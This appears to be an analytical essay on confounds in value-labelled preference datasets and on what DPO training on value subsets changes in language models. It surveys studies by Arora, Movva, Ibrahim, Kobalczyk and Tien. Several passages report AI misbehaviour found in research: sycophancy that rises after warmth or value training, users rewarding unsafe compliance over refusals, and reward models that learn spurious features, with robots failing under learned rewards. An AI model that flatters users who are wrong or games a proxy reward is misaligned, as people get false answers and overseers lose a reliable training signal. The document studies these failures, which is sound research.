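Headings, lists and bold text were the most common features that Movva and colleagues found in LMArena, and users preferred them. In Community Alignment, a response in paragraphs won only about a quarter of the time against one with bullet points. Annotators also differed more on this feature than on any other, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs.

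Findeis and colleagues also rank structured formatting first among the traits that LMArena users favour, with a strength of 0.17, just ahead of verbosity at 0.16. The two studies' measures are closely related. If the response with a trait wins in a share p of the pairs where the trait differs, the agreement beyond chance and the change in win rate are both 2p − 1. Multiplying Movva and colleagues' change in win rate by how often the feature occurs gives 0.19 × 0.45, or about 0.09, which is about half of 0.17. The studies define formatting differently, but part of the gap may be due to length, since longer answers usually have more formatting and Findeis and colleagues don't hold length constant.

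Formatting seems to matter less in HH-RLHF, where none of the 24 features that Movva and colleagues could describe concerns lists or headings. If paired responses there rarely differ in formatting, it can't be much of a confound. Where formatting does vary, a value may come with a particular format. Responses to someone who writes about a bereavement, for example, will more often give comfort in paragraphs and practical steps in a list, so an empathy subset could teach a model to avoid lists. In a dataset like Community Alignment, where annotators disliked paragraphs, many of the pairs in that subset would be flipped.

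### Tone and uncertainty

Each dataset has its own autoencoder and features, so to compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues had a language model judge 10,000 pairs from each on the same twelve features. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly preferred an informal tone, the feature PRISM's annotators disliked most. PRISM encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects, where a joke or a casual remark may seem out of place.

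These differences matter for several of the fifteen values, including humor and empathy. The humorous response was rejected in 54% of Arora and colleagues' humor pairs, which is consistent with the preferences in HH-RLHF but would probably not hold for pairs from Reddit. Reddit users preferred encouragement and anecdotes to practical guidance (+10 points), while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disliked a focus on emotions and empathy (−5 points).

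Preferences about uncertainty are more consistent, and they conflict with the example of honesty in Arora and colleagues' instructions to annotators. In the preference data for Tulu 3, an open family of models, Movva and colleagues found that statements about being an AI and about its capabilities or limitations, which match that example almost exactly, lowered the win rate by 20 points. HH-RLHF's annotators disliked uncertainty and deflection, and Findeis and colleagues found a weak preference in LMArena against responses that acknowledge their limitations (−0.05).

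This may help explain why annotators rejected the honest response in 55% of the honesty pairs. But they may have objected to the lack of an answer rather than to the honesty, because the HH-RLHF feature covers responses that express uncertainty *instead of* answering directly. Movva and colleagues point out that a model trained on the original preferences could learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty. A model trained on an honesty subset with flipped pairs could instead learn to deflect questions it can answer.

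### Refusal

Refusal had the largest effect of any feature that Movva and colleagues found in LMArena. In the pairs with the highest scores, one response correctly refused a toxic request, but users nearly always chose the other, which usually contained unsafe content. Movva and colleagues later reversed the labels of such pairs to make reward models safer. Annotators of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF instead preferred refusals. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a response that fulfilled a harmful request won only about a third of the time.

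*Preference learning in shades of gray* nevertheless concludes that refusal doesn't strongly separate chosen from rejected responses in HH-RLHF. The two findings are compatible, because a strong preference can look negligible in an average if it applies to few pairs. A change of 14 points in 9% of pairs comes to about 0.01 when averaged over the whole dataset. The same calculation for LMArena gives −0.31 × 0.16, or −0.05, which matches the strength that Findeis and colleagues report for refusal there.

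Such averages can mislead anyone who selects pairs by value, because the selected pairs aren't a random sample. If responses are often labeled "legality" or "privacy" because they refuse, the exactly-one rule will select pairs in which only one response refuses. Such pairs could then make up most of the subset, even if they make up less than a tenth of the dataset.

General-purpose preference data can also unintentionally favour compliance. In the Tulu 3 data, fulfilling requests that violate content guidelines raised the win rate by 10 points. Bhalla and colleagues found that models were easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers after training on Dolci, another widely used open preference dataset.

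Researchers who rank the values that models express face the same confound. One test uses about 44,000 requests that each set two values against each other. A language model rates each answer against a scale of example responses, which runs from strongly opposing a value to strongly favouring it. For some values, the examples at the top of the scale are consistently refusals. A response may, for instance, get the highest rating for intellectual property rights by declining the request. A model that often refuses will then seem to favour intellectual property rights, even if it declined for another reason.

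A 2026 analysis scored each value by the share of refusals among the examples that favour it most, then compared these scores with the value rankings of twelve leading models. The correlation was strongly positive for Claude models and strongly negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Many of the apparent differences between these models' values could therefore reflect how readily they refuse.

The researchers then removed refusals from the test by generating new requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't refuse and new example responses without refusals. When they compared models before and after further training, changes in the models' values still correlated with the original refusal scores, though less than before. This is probably because models that express one safety-related value tend to express others too, even when there is nothing to refuse. Refusal is therefore partly a confound in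 such rankings and partly a sign of more general caution, which remains when refusals are removed from the test.

### A topic that looks like a rejected value

In Community Alignment, annotators preferred responses that emphasised sustainability only a third of the time. Movva and colleagues conclude that annotators rejected these responses because sustainability wasn't relevant to the request. For example, when one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the rejected response said that sustainability should come first and suggested renting or buying second-hand. When another user wanted to build a website, the rejected response began with the environmental impact of web hosting. A lack of interest in the environment seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

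Other results from the same dataset support this. Annotators also disliked responses that emphasised technology, community ties, luxury or spiritual reflection, and it is hard to think of a single worldview that rejects all of these along with sustainability. They most liked direct, practical answers that didn't turn the question into an ethical or social one (+36 points). The pattern probably arose because the model was instructed to write responses with diverse values, which led it to bring up values that the user hadn't raised.

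The preference against sustainability varied with annotators' country and political views, so some of them may have objected to the value itself and not only to irrelevant mentions of it. The mention in one rejected response was also on topic, since it gave environmental concerns as a reason for the growth of remote work.

A model trained on the original preferences could learn to avoid sustainability even when a user asks about it. Selecting these pairs by value with the exactly-one rule would instead produce a sustainability subset in which about two thirds of the pairs are flipped, and many of them would reward an answer that strays from the question. A model trained on this subset might learn to mention renewable energy to someone who wants help with a website. The label "sustainability" would be correct for all of these pairs, so checking label precision wouldn't reveal the problem.

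### The source dataset as a confound

Developers often train on several preference datasets at once, and Movva and colleagues warn that opposite preferences in these datasets may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways. Suppose a developer pools equal numbers of response pairs from LMArena and PKU-SafeRLHF, where one response in each pair refuses a harmful request. The refusal wins about 34.5% of the time in the LMArena pairs and 67% in the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, or about 51% overall. Someone who saw only the pooled result might conclude that annotators don't care about refusal, although the two groups have strong and opposite preferences about it.

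A model trained on a mixture of the two datasets may learn to refuse prompts like those in PKU-SafeRLHF and comply with prompts like those in LMArena, rather than refuse both at an intermediate rate. It can do this because its reward depends on the prompt as well as the response.

In a value-specific subset, the source has a less obvious effect. Both responses in a pair come from the same dataset, so training can't reward one source over another. But the source affects which other features differ within the pair. For a value v and a feature such as refusal, the average gap between the rewarded response and the other one is

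G(v) = Σ s_d(v) · G_d(v)

where s_d(v) is the share of the subset's pairs that come from dataset d, G_d(v) is the average gap in those pairs, and the sum runs over all the datasets.

In an invented example, privacy and fairness have the same link to refusal. In a safety dataset, the response that expresses either value is a refusal 30 percentage points more often than the other response. In a general dataset, it is a refusal 5 points less often.

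| Subset | Pairs from the safety dataset | Pairs from the general dataset | Average gap in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × (−5) = +23 points |
| Fairness | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × (−5) = +2 points |

A model trained on the privacy subset would probably refuse more than one trained on the fairness subset, but because the two subsets' pairs came from different datasets, not because of the values themselves. The same applies to differences in length, formatting and tone, since each dataset has its own prompts and its own models writing the responses.

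Flipping doesn't solve this, because it doesn't change the shares s_d(v). If a researcher keeps only unflipped pairs, and a value's pairs come mainly from one dataset, those pairs also reflect the preferences of that dataset's annotators.

It's uncertain how much this affects Arora and colleagues' subsets. The sharpest conflicts that Movva and colleagues found involve LMArena and Reddit, which Arora and colleagues didn't use, and the annotators of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF agree about harmful requests. Movva and colleagues didn't analyse UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. But the four datasets have very different purposes. Pairs about violence, deception or legality probably come mostly from the two that focus on safety, while pairs about creativity may come mostly from the other two. The published subset sizes are totals over all four datasets, so they don't show how much of each subset comes from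 each dataset.

Even a single dataset can contain several sources in this sense. HH-RLHF, for example, has separate tasks for helpfulness and harm. Its annotators disliked both deflection and compliance with violent or illegal requests, so whether they preferred a refusal depended largely on the request.

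## What changes in a model trained on a value-specific subset?

In Arora and colleagues' experiments, training on a value-specific subset made base models, which had only learned to predict text, express the value several times as often. Models that already worked as assistants changed little unless a prompt also told them to express the value. The trained and prompted models also validated users more and refused harmful requests at different rates, but the experiments can't show how much of this came from the selected pairs.

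### How often models expressed the target value

The eight models date from 2024 and have 8 to 13 billion parameters. They are versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mistral NeMo at different stages of training. Base versions have had no assistant training, SFT versions have had supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and Instruct versions have had their developer's full assistant training.

Arora and colleagues trained each model separately on each of the fifteen subsets, using DPO with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. This produced 120 trained models for each of the four settings they tried for β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Their main results are for β = 0.1.

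The test used 6,360 of IssueBench's writing requests on political issues. These framed each issue positively, negatively and neutrally, in ten templates. Mistral, which had also labelled the training data, then listed the values in each response. The table shows how often the list included the target value, averaged over the fifteen values. In the prompt conditions, a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) included an explicit request for the target value.

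| Model | Neither (%) | Prompt only (%) | Training only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Base | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 27.4 |
| OLMo 2 Base | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 18.7 |
| Mistral Base | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.1 SFT | 3.0 | 33.8 | 4.1 | 38.2 |
| OLMo 2 SFT | 2.8 | 25.5 | 4.1 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 2.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |
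| Mistral Instruct | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |

Training alone raised the rate from 1.4% to 8.8% in Llama's base version, but only from 2.8% to 4.5% in Mistral's Instruct version. Across the five SFT and Instruct models, training alone added 1.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

The prompt and training together brought the Instruct models to between 21.5% and 56.4%. Most of this was due to the prompt, which alone achieved 16.2% to 53.8%. In the five SFT and Instruct models, training added 2.6 to 5.9 points to the prompt's effect. Those gains are about as large as the standard errors of the averages, which are 4 to 7 points because the values differ so much from one another. A value-by-value comparison would be more precise, since the same fifteen values appear in every column, but Arora and colleagues don't report one.

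The prompt alone had almost no effect on base models, but after training, the same prompt raised the rate by another 13 to 19 points. Perhaps training on thousands of assistant responses taught these models to follow instructions, which almost any preference data might have done. Arora and colleagues also used a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins, for all trained models but not for base models that had only the prompt. The jump from 1.2% to 27.4% in Llama's base version is therefore weak evidence that selecting data by value mattered.

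### A weaker penalty for drifting

Training had a larger effect when β was smaller. With both prompt and training, the average over the fifteen values was 39.7% at β = 0.01, 21.5% at 0.1, 19.0% at 0.3 and 17.5% at 0.9. Between β = 0.01 and 0.1, open-mindedness differed the most (55.2% and 16.6%), followed by fairness, privacy and honesty. Empathy barely differed (68.6% and 70.6%), although it had by far the largest subset.

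Arora and colleagues describe these figures as averages over all models, but the eight models in the table above average 33.5% with prompt and training, not 21.5%. The figure for Llama's Instruct version is exactly 21.5%, so the breakdown by β may describe that model alone. If it does, training added about 1 point to the effect of the prompt at the highest β and about 24 points at the lowest.

The small gains at β = 0.1 therefore show only that these pairs had little effect under a common default setting, not that selected pairs can hardly change an assistant model. Arora and colleagues measured side effects at β = 0.1, so it's unclear what the stronger training at β = 0.01 did to accuracy or refusals.

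### Other values in the outputs

The models also expressed values that Arora and colleagues hadn't selected for. When training was combined with a prompt, models trained on creativity also expressed innovation, those trained on honesty expressed respect and transparency, and those trained on justice expressed fairness and equality.

Some of these combinations may have little to do with training. "Justice" and "fairness" are near-synonyms, and the labelling model could list both for the same sentence. Suppose 80% of an untrained model's essays that express justice also express fairness. If training then makes justice more common, fairness will become more common too, even if the model has learned nothing separate about fairness.

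Some values were common even in models trained on a different target. Among the SFT and Instruct models, respect was one of the five most common values for twelve of the fifteen targets, including violence and deception. Among the base models, empathy was in the top five for twelve of the fourteen targets other than empathy itself. These rankings measure only how common each value was in the models' essays on political issues after training, so a value that ranked high for nearly every target may have been just as common before.

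When SFT and Instruct models were trained to express violence or deception, the target value was not among their top five. The models trained for deception most often expressed transparency and accountability. Arora and colleagues conclude that the models' earlier safety training took precedence. The violence subset was also very small, and a model has few opportunities to express violence in an essay about cryptocurrency regulation.

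Arora and colleagues also counted how many different values each model expressed. The prompt reduced this number in all models. Training alone raised it slightly in the SFT and Instruct models and more clearly in the base models. Instructing a model to express one value thus seems to make it express fewer other values, while training it on that value's subset does not.

### Benchmark scores

Scores on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) hardly changed. The largest average change was a gain of 0.05, for Llama's Instruct version on GSM8K, and nearly all the others were 0.01 or less. Arora and colleagues don't give the unit, but if the scores are fractions of 1, the largest gain is five percentage points.

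TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, varied more. Averaged over the fifteen values, the score fell by 5.63 in Llama's base version and rose by 4.21 in its Instruct version. Training on the honesty subset in particular raised the Instruct models' scores. This is some evidence that models learn more than a way of talking from that subset, because TruthfulQA doesn't depend on the labelling model.

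### Human-like language and refusals

Arora and colleagues measured human-like language with AnthroBench, a set of prompts that test for fourteen behaviours. In one prompt, the user describes a situation and how they feel about it, then asks if the model can relate. OpenAI's o4-mini then judges whether the response claims a similar experience. In an earlier validation with 37 human raters, judge models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another.

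Averaged over the eight models, training on any of the fifteen values increased empathy and validation of the user. In Mistral's Instruct version, the model trained for open-mindedness showed the most empathy and emotion, more than the one trained for empathy. The humor model claimed to have a physical body. Expressions of desire became less common for every value, which Arora and colleagues attribute to the original models already expressing desires often.

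The paper concludes that value induction makes models more sycophantic. But AnthroBench defines validation as affirming the user's opinions, feelings and experiences as legitimate, which can be appropriate. Someone upset about a cancelled wedding may need to hear that their reaction is understandable. A test for sycophancy has to include users who are wrong, and AnthroBench doesn't check whether they are.

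Arora and colleagues measured refusals with AdvBench, which contains 500 harmful instructions on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. Inducing empathy, honesty, legality or privacy made models refuse more often, while inducing violence or deception made them refuse less often. Inducing creativity reduced refusals the most. Arora and colleagues call the overall pattern intuitive but not obvious, because the preference pairs for positive values don't all come from safety datasets.

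The result for creativity is harder to explain by the value alone. A model told to be creative may treat a request for a threatening letter as a writing exercise. The prompt could cause this even if training on the creativity subset contributed nothing.

### What the comparison with the original model leaves open

Arora and colleagues measured refusals and human-like language in models that had both the training and the prompt, and compared them with the original model, which had neither. Write Y for an outcome such as the refusal rate. The difference they report for a value v has two parts:

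Y_both(v) − Y_neither = [Y_prompt(v) − Y_neither] + [Y_both(v) − Y_prompt(v)]

The first bracket is the effect of the prompt, and the second is what training adds to it. The table above gives all the terms for value expression. In the SFT and Instruct models, the first bracket makes up between 72% and 95% of the total. For refusals and human-like language, Arora and colleagues report only the total. A model instructed to express legality may refuse harmful requests more often without any training.

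Even the second bracket mixes several effects. Any further preference training on assistant responses could produce part of it. Suppose, as an invented example, that validation rises by 12 points after training for empathy and by 10 points after training for violence. At most 2 of the 12 points are then specific to empathy, and the other 10 may come from preference training in general. Validation increased for all fifteen values, which is consistent with such a general effect. Testing this requires a control subset, such as a random sample of the same size or one with the same length gap, but Arora and colleagues report neither.

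The refusal results are stronger in this respect because honesty models refused more and deception models refused less, and an effect common to all preference training can't explain both. But the two groups of models also had opposite prompts, and their subsets differed greatly in size and probably in which datasets supplied the pairs.

Measuring value expression has a further problem because the same labelling model chose the training pairs and scored the outputs. If it tends to label formal responses as expressing honesty, the honesty subset will reward formality, the trained model will write more formally, and the labelling model will apply the honesty label more often, even though readers might notice only the formality. The larger models that checked the training labels could also have scored the outputs, but they would share some of these tendencies.

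Arora and colleagues tested whether their results depend on the training method. They retrained Mistral's Instruct version with ORPO, which combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning and needs no reference model. For each target value, they correlated how often the ORPO and DPO versions expressed each value. The correlation averaged 0.95 and was lowest for engagement (0.77) and honesty (0.82). Changing the temperature, which controls how random the wording is, made even less difference, with correlations of 0.998.

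These checks show that the measurements are stable, but they can't show what caused the changes, because the ORPO and DPO versions had the same starting model, training pairs, test prompts and labelling model. If the preferred responses in the pairs are more formal as well as more honest, both methods can make the model more formal. The correlation would also be high even if neither method had changed the model much.

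### Comparison with other kinds of fine-tuning

Comparing a value-trained model with models fine-tuned for unrelated purposes shows which effects fine-tuning has in general. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, using Llama-2 7B. They trained 154 versions, each on a different set of priorities among Schwartz's ten values. Of these sets, 140 came from respondents to the European Social Survey, and 14 were extreme cases in which only one value or one group of related values mattered. Each version learned to write arguments that fit its priorities and to predict how strongly it would agree with statements about values.

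The table compares their average with the original model, a version given the value priorities only in its prompt, and four versions fine-tuned for other tasks. The first measure is the probability of toxic text after a provocative opening. The second is how often the model's continuation of a sentence about a demographic group is negative.

| Version of Llama-2 7B | Toxic text (%) | Negative about a group (%) |
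|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 17.02 | 7.59 |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 4.89 | 15.85 |
| Dolly (instructions) | 5.92 | 15.48 |
| Grammar correction | 5.16 | 11.66 |
| Samsum (dialogue summaries) | 17.61 | 22.44 |
| Value priorities in the prompt | 17.71 | 16.31 |
| Value priorities by training | 30.93 | 18.49 |

Models made negative statements about groups more often after every kind of fine-tuning. The rate more than doubled after value training, but it rose more after training to summarise dialogues. A study that compared value-trained models only with the original model, as Arora and colleagues' study did, could easily have attributed the whole increase to values.

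Toxicity was higher in the value-trained models than in any of the others, so fine-tuning in general is a less likely explanation. Toxic training texts don't explain it either, since Choi and colleagues found only five samples out of more than 8,000 with a toxicity score above 50%, and none above 70%. But the value data consisted of arguments about social issues, unlike the data for the other tasks. Training on one-sided arguments may itself make a model's language harsher, whichever values they express.

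Choi and colleagues also compared the 154 models with one another. For each type of harmful request, they fitted a regression of the form

share of harmful responses = a + b₁v₁ + … + b₁₀v₁₀

where v₁ to v₁₀ are the weights that a model's training gave to the ten values. An effect common to all the models goes into the constant a, so the coefficients b₁ to b₁₀ reflect only differences between values. Hedonism went with more harmful responses about sexual content and physical harm. Achievement went with less hate speech.

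Choi and colleagues interpret these links through research on human psychology, but they explain one of them by the training texts. Models that gave more weight to power produced less deception and violence. Arguments labelled "power" in the dataset often call for preventing violence, and the models may have learned that position along with the value. Some links may also be due to chance, since ten values and 25 types of request give 250 coefficients, of which about 12 would pass a 5% significance test by chance alone.

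### Training on the same conversations in two styles

A closer control uses the same conversations and changes only how the responses are written. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 responses from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content and factual accuracy unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses. People rated the new models' responses as warmer, so the evidence that training made them warmer doesn't depend on the model that wrote the data.

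The warm models' error rate was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models' across four sets of questions on facts, misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The difference was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, which is direct evidence of sycophancy.

Ibrahim and colleagues then tested several other explanations:

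- *Response length.* The warm models' responses were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter responses were more often wrong. After adjustment for length, the difference in errors was still 6.99 points.
- *Fine-tuning in general.* They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below.
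- *Loss of ability or safeguards.* Scores on MMLU and GSM8K were similar before and after, except for a drop of 8.6 points on MMLU in the smallest model. The warm models refused AdvBench's harmful requests about as often as the originals.

The cold models are the most useful comparison, because an effect of the conversations or the training procedure should appear in both styles. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the styles may differ in more than warmth. The cold responses were deliberately concise, for example, so part of the contrast could come from how directly a model answers.

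Like Arora and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues found little change on standard benchmarks, apart from the one small model. Arora and colleagues nonetheless contrast the two results, describing the other work as finding losses on MMLU and other question-answering tests. Ibrahim and colleagues' models lost accuracy when answering factual questions in free text, especially when users were sad or mistaken. Arora and colleagues didn't test such conversations, so their empathy models might have the same weakness.

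The studies found different effects on refusals. Warmth training left refusals unchanged on AdvBench, while inducing empathy increased them. The prompt could explain the difference, as could the refusals in the safety datasets that Arora and colleagues took some of their pairs from.

### Changing only the value signal

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, kept the texts identical and changed only their ratings. They had three models rate 594 statements about Schwartz's values, such as one about aiming high and working hard, on a scale from 1 to 6. They then fine-tuned each model to give the lowest rating to statements about one value and its usual ratings to all the others. They trained a control model in the same way on the same statements, but left all the ratings unchanged. Any difference between the two models should come from the new ratings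 for the target value.

The main test used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict. In one post, someone refuses to lend money to a struggling friend. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the person who refused. The researchers measured how much probability shifted towards the expected judgement, counting a move of 5 points from one verdict to its opposite as 10. Compared with the control, the average shift was 5.1 for Falcon3, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 and 18.5 for Qwen3.

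Conformity was an exception. Models learned to rate statements about it lower, but their judgements of the posts didn't shift in the expected direction. Nie and colleagues noticed that most of these statements were about following rules and showing restraint, while statements about other values more often described actions. When they rewrote the conformity statements to describe actions, the shift became positive in all three models. Rewriting the universalism statements to describe restraint changed Qwen3's shift from +14.6 to −11.8. The value and ratings stayed the same in both versions, so the wording of the training texts can matter as much as the value they express.

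Nie and colleagues also tried DPO on the same statements, pairing each with an opposite version. The average shifts were 1.1, −3.6 and 0.3, far smaller than with supervised fine-tuning. This is another sign that preference pairs can be a weak way to change values in models that already have assistant training, although survey statements are an unusual kind of preference data.

### Reversing the marks

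Preference pairs allow another strict comparison: train one model on the original marks and another on the same pairs with every mark reversed. Suppose support for a policy rises by 50 points with the original marks and falls by 30 with the reversed ones. Half the difference, 40 points, is due to which side training rewarded. The average of the two changes, +10, is common to both models and could come from the texts or from training in general.

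Bhatia and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on their generated pairs of opposing responses. The table shows how much the model's support for immigration changed when training rewarded the supportive responses, compared with training on UltraFeedback. PPO is a reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model, and SimPO is a variant of DPO without a reference model.

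| Method | UltraFeedback | Generated pairs with opposite stances |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 |
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 |

Only DPO had a much larger effect with the opposed pairs. With PPO, reversing the marks also made almost no difference, since support changed by −0.02 instead of 0.00. So a clear contrast between the two responses isn't enough to change the model much if the method keeps it close to where it started.

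The contrast clearly matters for DPO, the method Arora and colleagues used. But Bhatia and colleagues tested only pairs that hardly differ in stance and pairs that take opposite stances, so their results don't show how large the difference has to be. The exactly-one rule guarantees only that the labels differ, so two responses with slightly different amounts of empathy can meet it.

Bhatia and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning sets most of a model's stances early in training. In the same Llama model, fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. The probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training. This is consistent with the larger effect of value training on base models, which hadn't been through supervised fine-tuning.

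The 2026 analysis that linked models' value rankings to refusals includes similar runs with Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning had made the model more cautious, and DPO then made it less so. When the researchers reversed the preference labels in a sample of the DPO data, the model became more cautious again, and its values changed more than with the original labels. Both runs used the same response pairs. Apparently, it was easier to push the model further in the direction of its earlier training than to reverse that training's effects.

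DPO on only the half of HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs that favoured less cautious responses made the model less cautious than DPO on all of them. Training only on pairs that opposed a dataset's overall trend had a weaker and less predictable effect. Selection can therefore strengthen an effect even though it leaves less data, because it removes pairs with the opposite effect.

DPO on HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs made the model less safe, even though the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones. The researchers attribute this to the chosen responses being much less safe than the model's own. The same could happen with a value-specific subset, because the exactly-one rule compares the two responses only with each other, and both may come from older models. If an Instruct model's usual answer is already more empathetic than the response that training rewards, the pair may teach it little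 empathy or even make it less empathetic.

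## Does a model learn the value or the feature that accompanies it?

If the response that expresses a value more strongly also has more of another feature in every pair, the data can't show which of the two the researcher wanted to reward. A model trained on these pairs still comes to rely on one, the other or a mixture, and in several experiments it relied more on whichever was easier to detect. Including a few pairs that break this pattern can help, but how much depends on the training method.

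### Two weights and one loss

In the earlier example of honest responses that are always 100 words longer, the loss for every pair is −log σ(a + b), where a is the reward's weight on honesty and b its weight on each 100 words of length. Any weights with the same sum fit equally well, even if they penalise honesty (a = −1, b = 3).

If we change five pairs in every hundred so that the honest response still wins but is 100 words shorter than the losing one, the loss for each of those five is −log σ(a − b), and the average loss now depends on the split between a and b.

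| Weight on honesty (a) | Weight on length (b) | Loss if the two always go together | Loss if 5% of pairs separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.127 | 0.155 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.227 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.127 | 0.321 |

Honesty now predicts the preferred response better than length does, but training may stop before the weights fully reflect this. If both weights start at zero, all hundred pairs initially push a up, while 95 push b up and five push it down, so b grows 90% as fast as a. A model that is trained only briefly, or that DPO's penalty keeps close to its starting point, will therefore give length almost as much weight as honesty. The five pairs gain influence later, as the model fits the other 95 better and these five account for more of the remaining loss.

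If the preferred response in every pair is both longer and more honest, how much the reward model relies on each feature depends on how strongly its internal representations encode them. Suppose the model is linear and the difference in length is three times as large in those representations as the difference in honesty. The weight on length then grows three times as fast and multiplies a difference three times as large, so length contributes 90% of the gap in reward. Real models aren't linear, but the calculation fits what Singhal and colleagues found in reward models that learned mostly from easy examples in which the longer response was preferred.

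Earlier training also affects which value a model learns from the same data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same chats, in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese. Before the fine-tuning, the researchers had trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. After the fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

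It's uncertain how long such early influences last. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which used different documents, the effects tended to disappear after further training in reasoning.

### Correlated scores in UltraFeedback

Many features in real data are strongly correlated, though few match perfectly. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) tested how such correlations affect reward models. They took the truthfulness and instruction-following scores from UltraFeedback, defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, and labeled the response with the higher reward as preferred. The reward models received the texts and the preference labels but not the two scores.

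The researchers built four training sets of 15,000 pairs, which differed in how closely a gap in truthfulness went with a gap in instruction-following.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs (%) | Accuracy when the two scores conflict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3 | 64.5 |
| 0.3 | 68.3 | 62.0 |
| 0.6 | 67.8 | 59.7 |
| 0.9 | 67.6 | 57.8 |

Accuracy on similar pairs hardly changed, so an ordinary test on held-out data would not have revealed the problem. Across all of UltraFeedback, the two scores have a correlation of 0.63, close to that in the third row.

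The decline has a simple statistical explanation. Only pairs in which the two scores favour different responses show how much each score counts. If the gaps follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

This is 50% when ρ is 0, 30% when it is 0.6 and 14% when it is 0.9.

### When annotators' aims match their prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also studied a confound that comes from the annotators. HH-RLHF's helpfulness and harm tasks drew different kinds of prompt, so a reward model that has to predict choices in both can learn to treat the type of prompt as part of an annotator's preferences. It may then fail to predict, for example, which answer to a provocative prompt a person interested only in helpfulness would choose.

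To test this, they used a version of HH-RLHF with synthetic labels for the missing combinations. They varied how often an annotator's aim matched the type of prompt, from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data. Each training set had 30,000 pairs.

They compared three reward models, all given the annotator's aim. The base model takes the aim as an input alongside the text. The multihead model builds a single representation of the text and passes it to one of two scoring parts, one for each aim. The adversarial model adds a network that predicts the aim from that representation, and training penalises representations that make the prediction easy, which should remove information about the type of prompt. The table shows accuracy on mismatched cases, such as a helpfulness judgement on a provocative prompt.

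| Aim matches prompt type in training (%) | Base (%) | Multihead (%) | Adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 60 | 59.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 |
| 70 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 |
| 80 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| 90 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

All three models improved on matched cases as the match tightened. The base model rose from 60.9% to 64.1% and the adversarial model from 66.3% to 68.4%. Someone who tested only on data like the original would have concluded that the tighter match was better.

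A few mismatched pairs helped the adversarial model much more than the base model. With 3,000 mismatched pairs out of 30,000 (a 90% match), the adversarial model scored 5.4 points higher than with none, which is more than half of the 10.2 points it gained when aim and prompt were unrelated. The base model gained only 1.0 of a possible 5.1 points. With no mismatched pairs, the adversarial model did slightly worse than the base model, so a better design could get more benefit from mismatched pairs but couldn't replace them.

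### High accuracy and failed robots

A learned reward can predict held-out preferences almost perfectly and still produce bad behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave an early systematic demonstration of this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used a known true reward to generate preferences between robot movements, then trained a reward model on 52,326 pairs. They then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and, for comparison, another to maximise the true reward.

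| Task | Reward model's test accuracy (%) | Success with the learned reward (%) | Success with the true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feed a person | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

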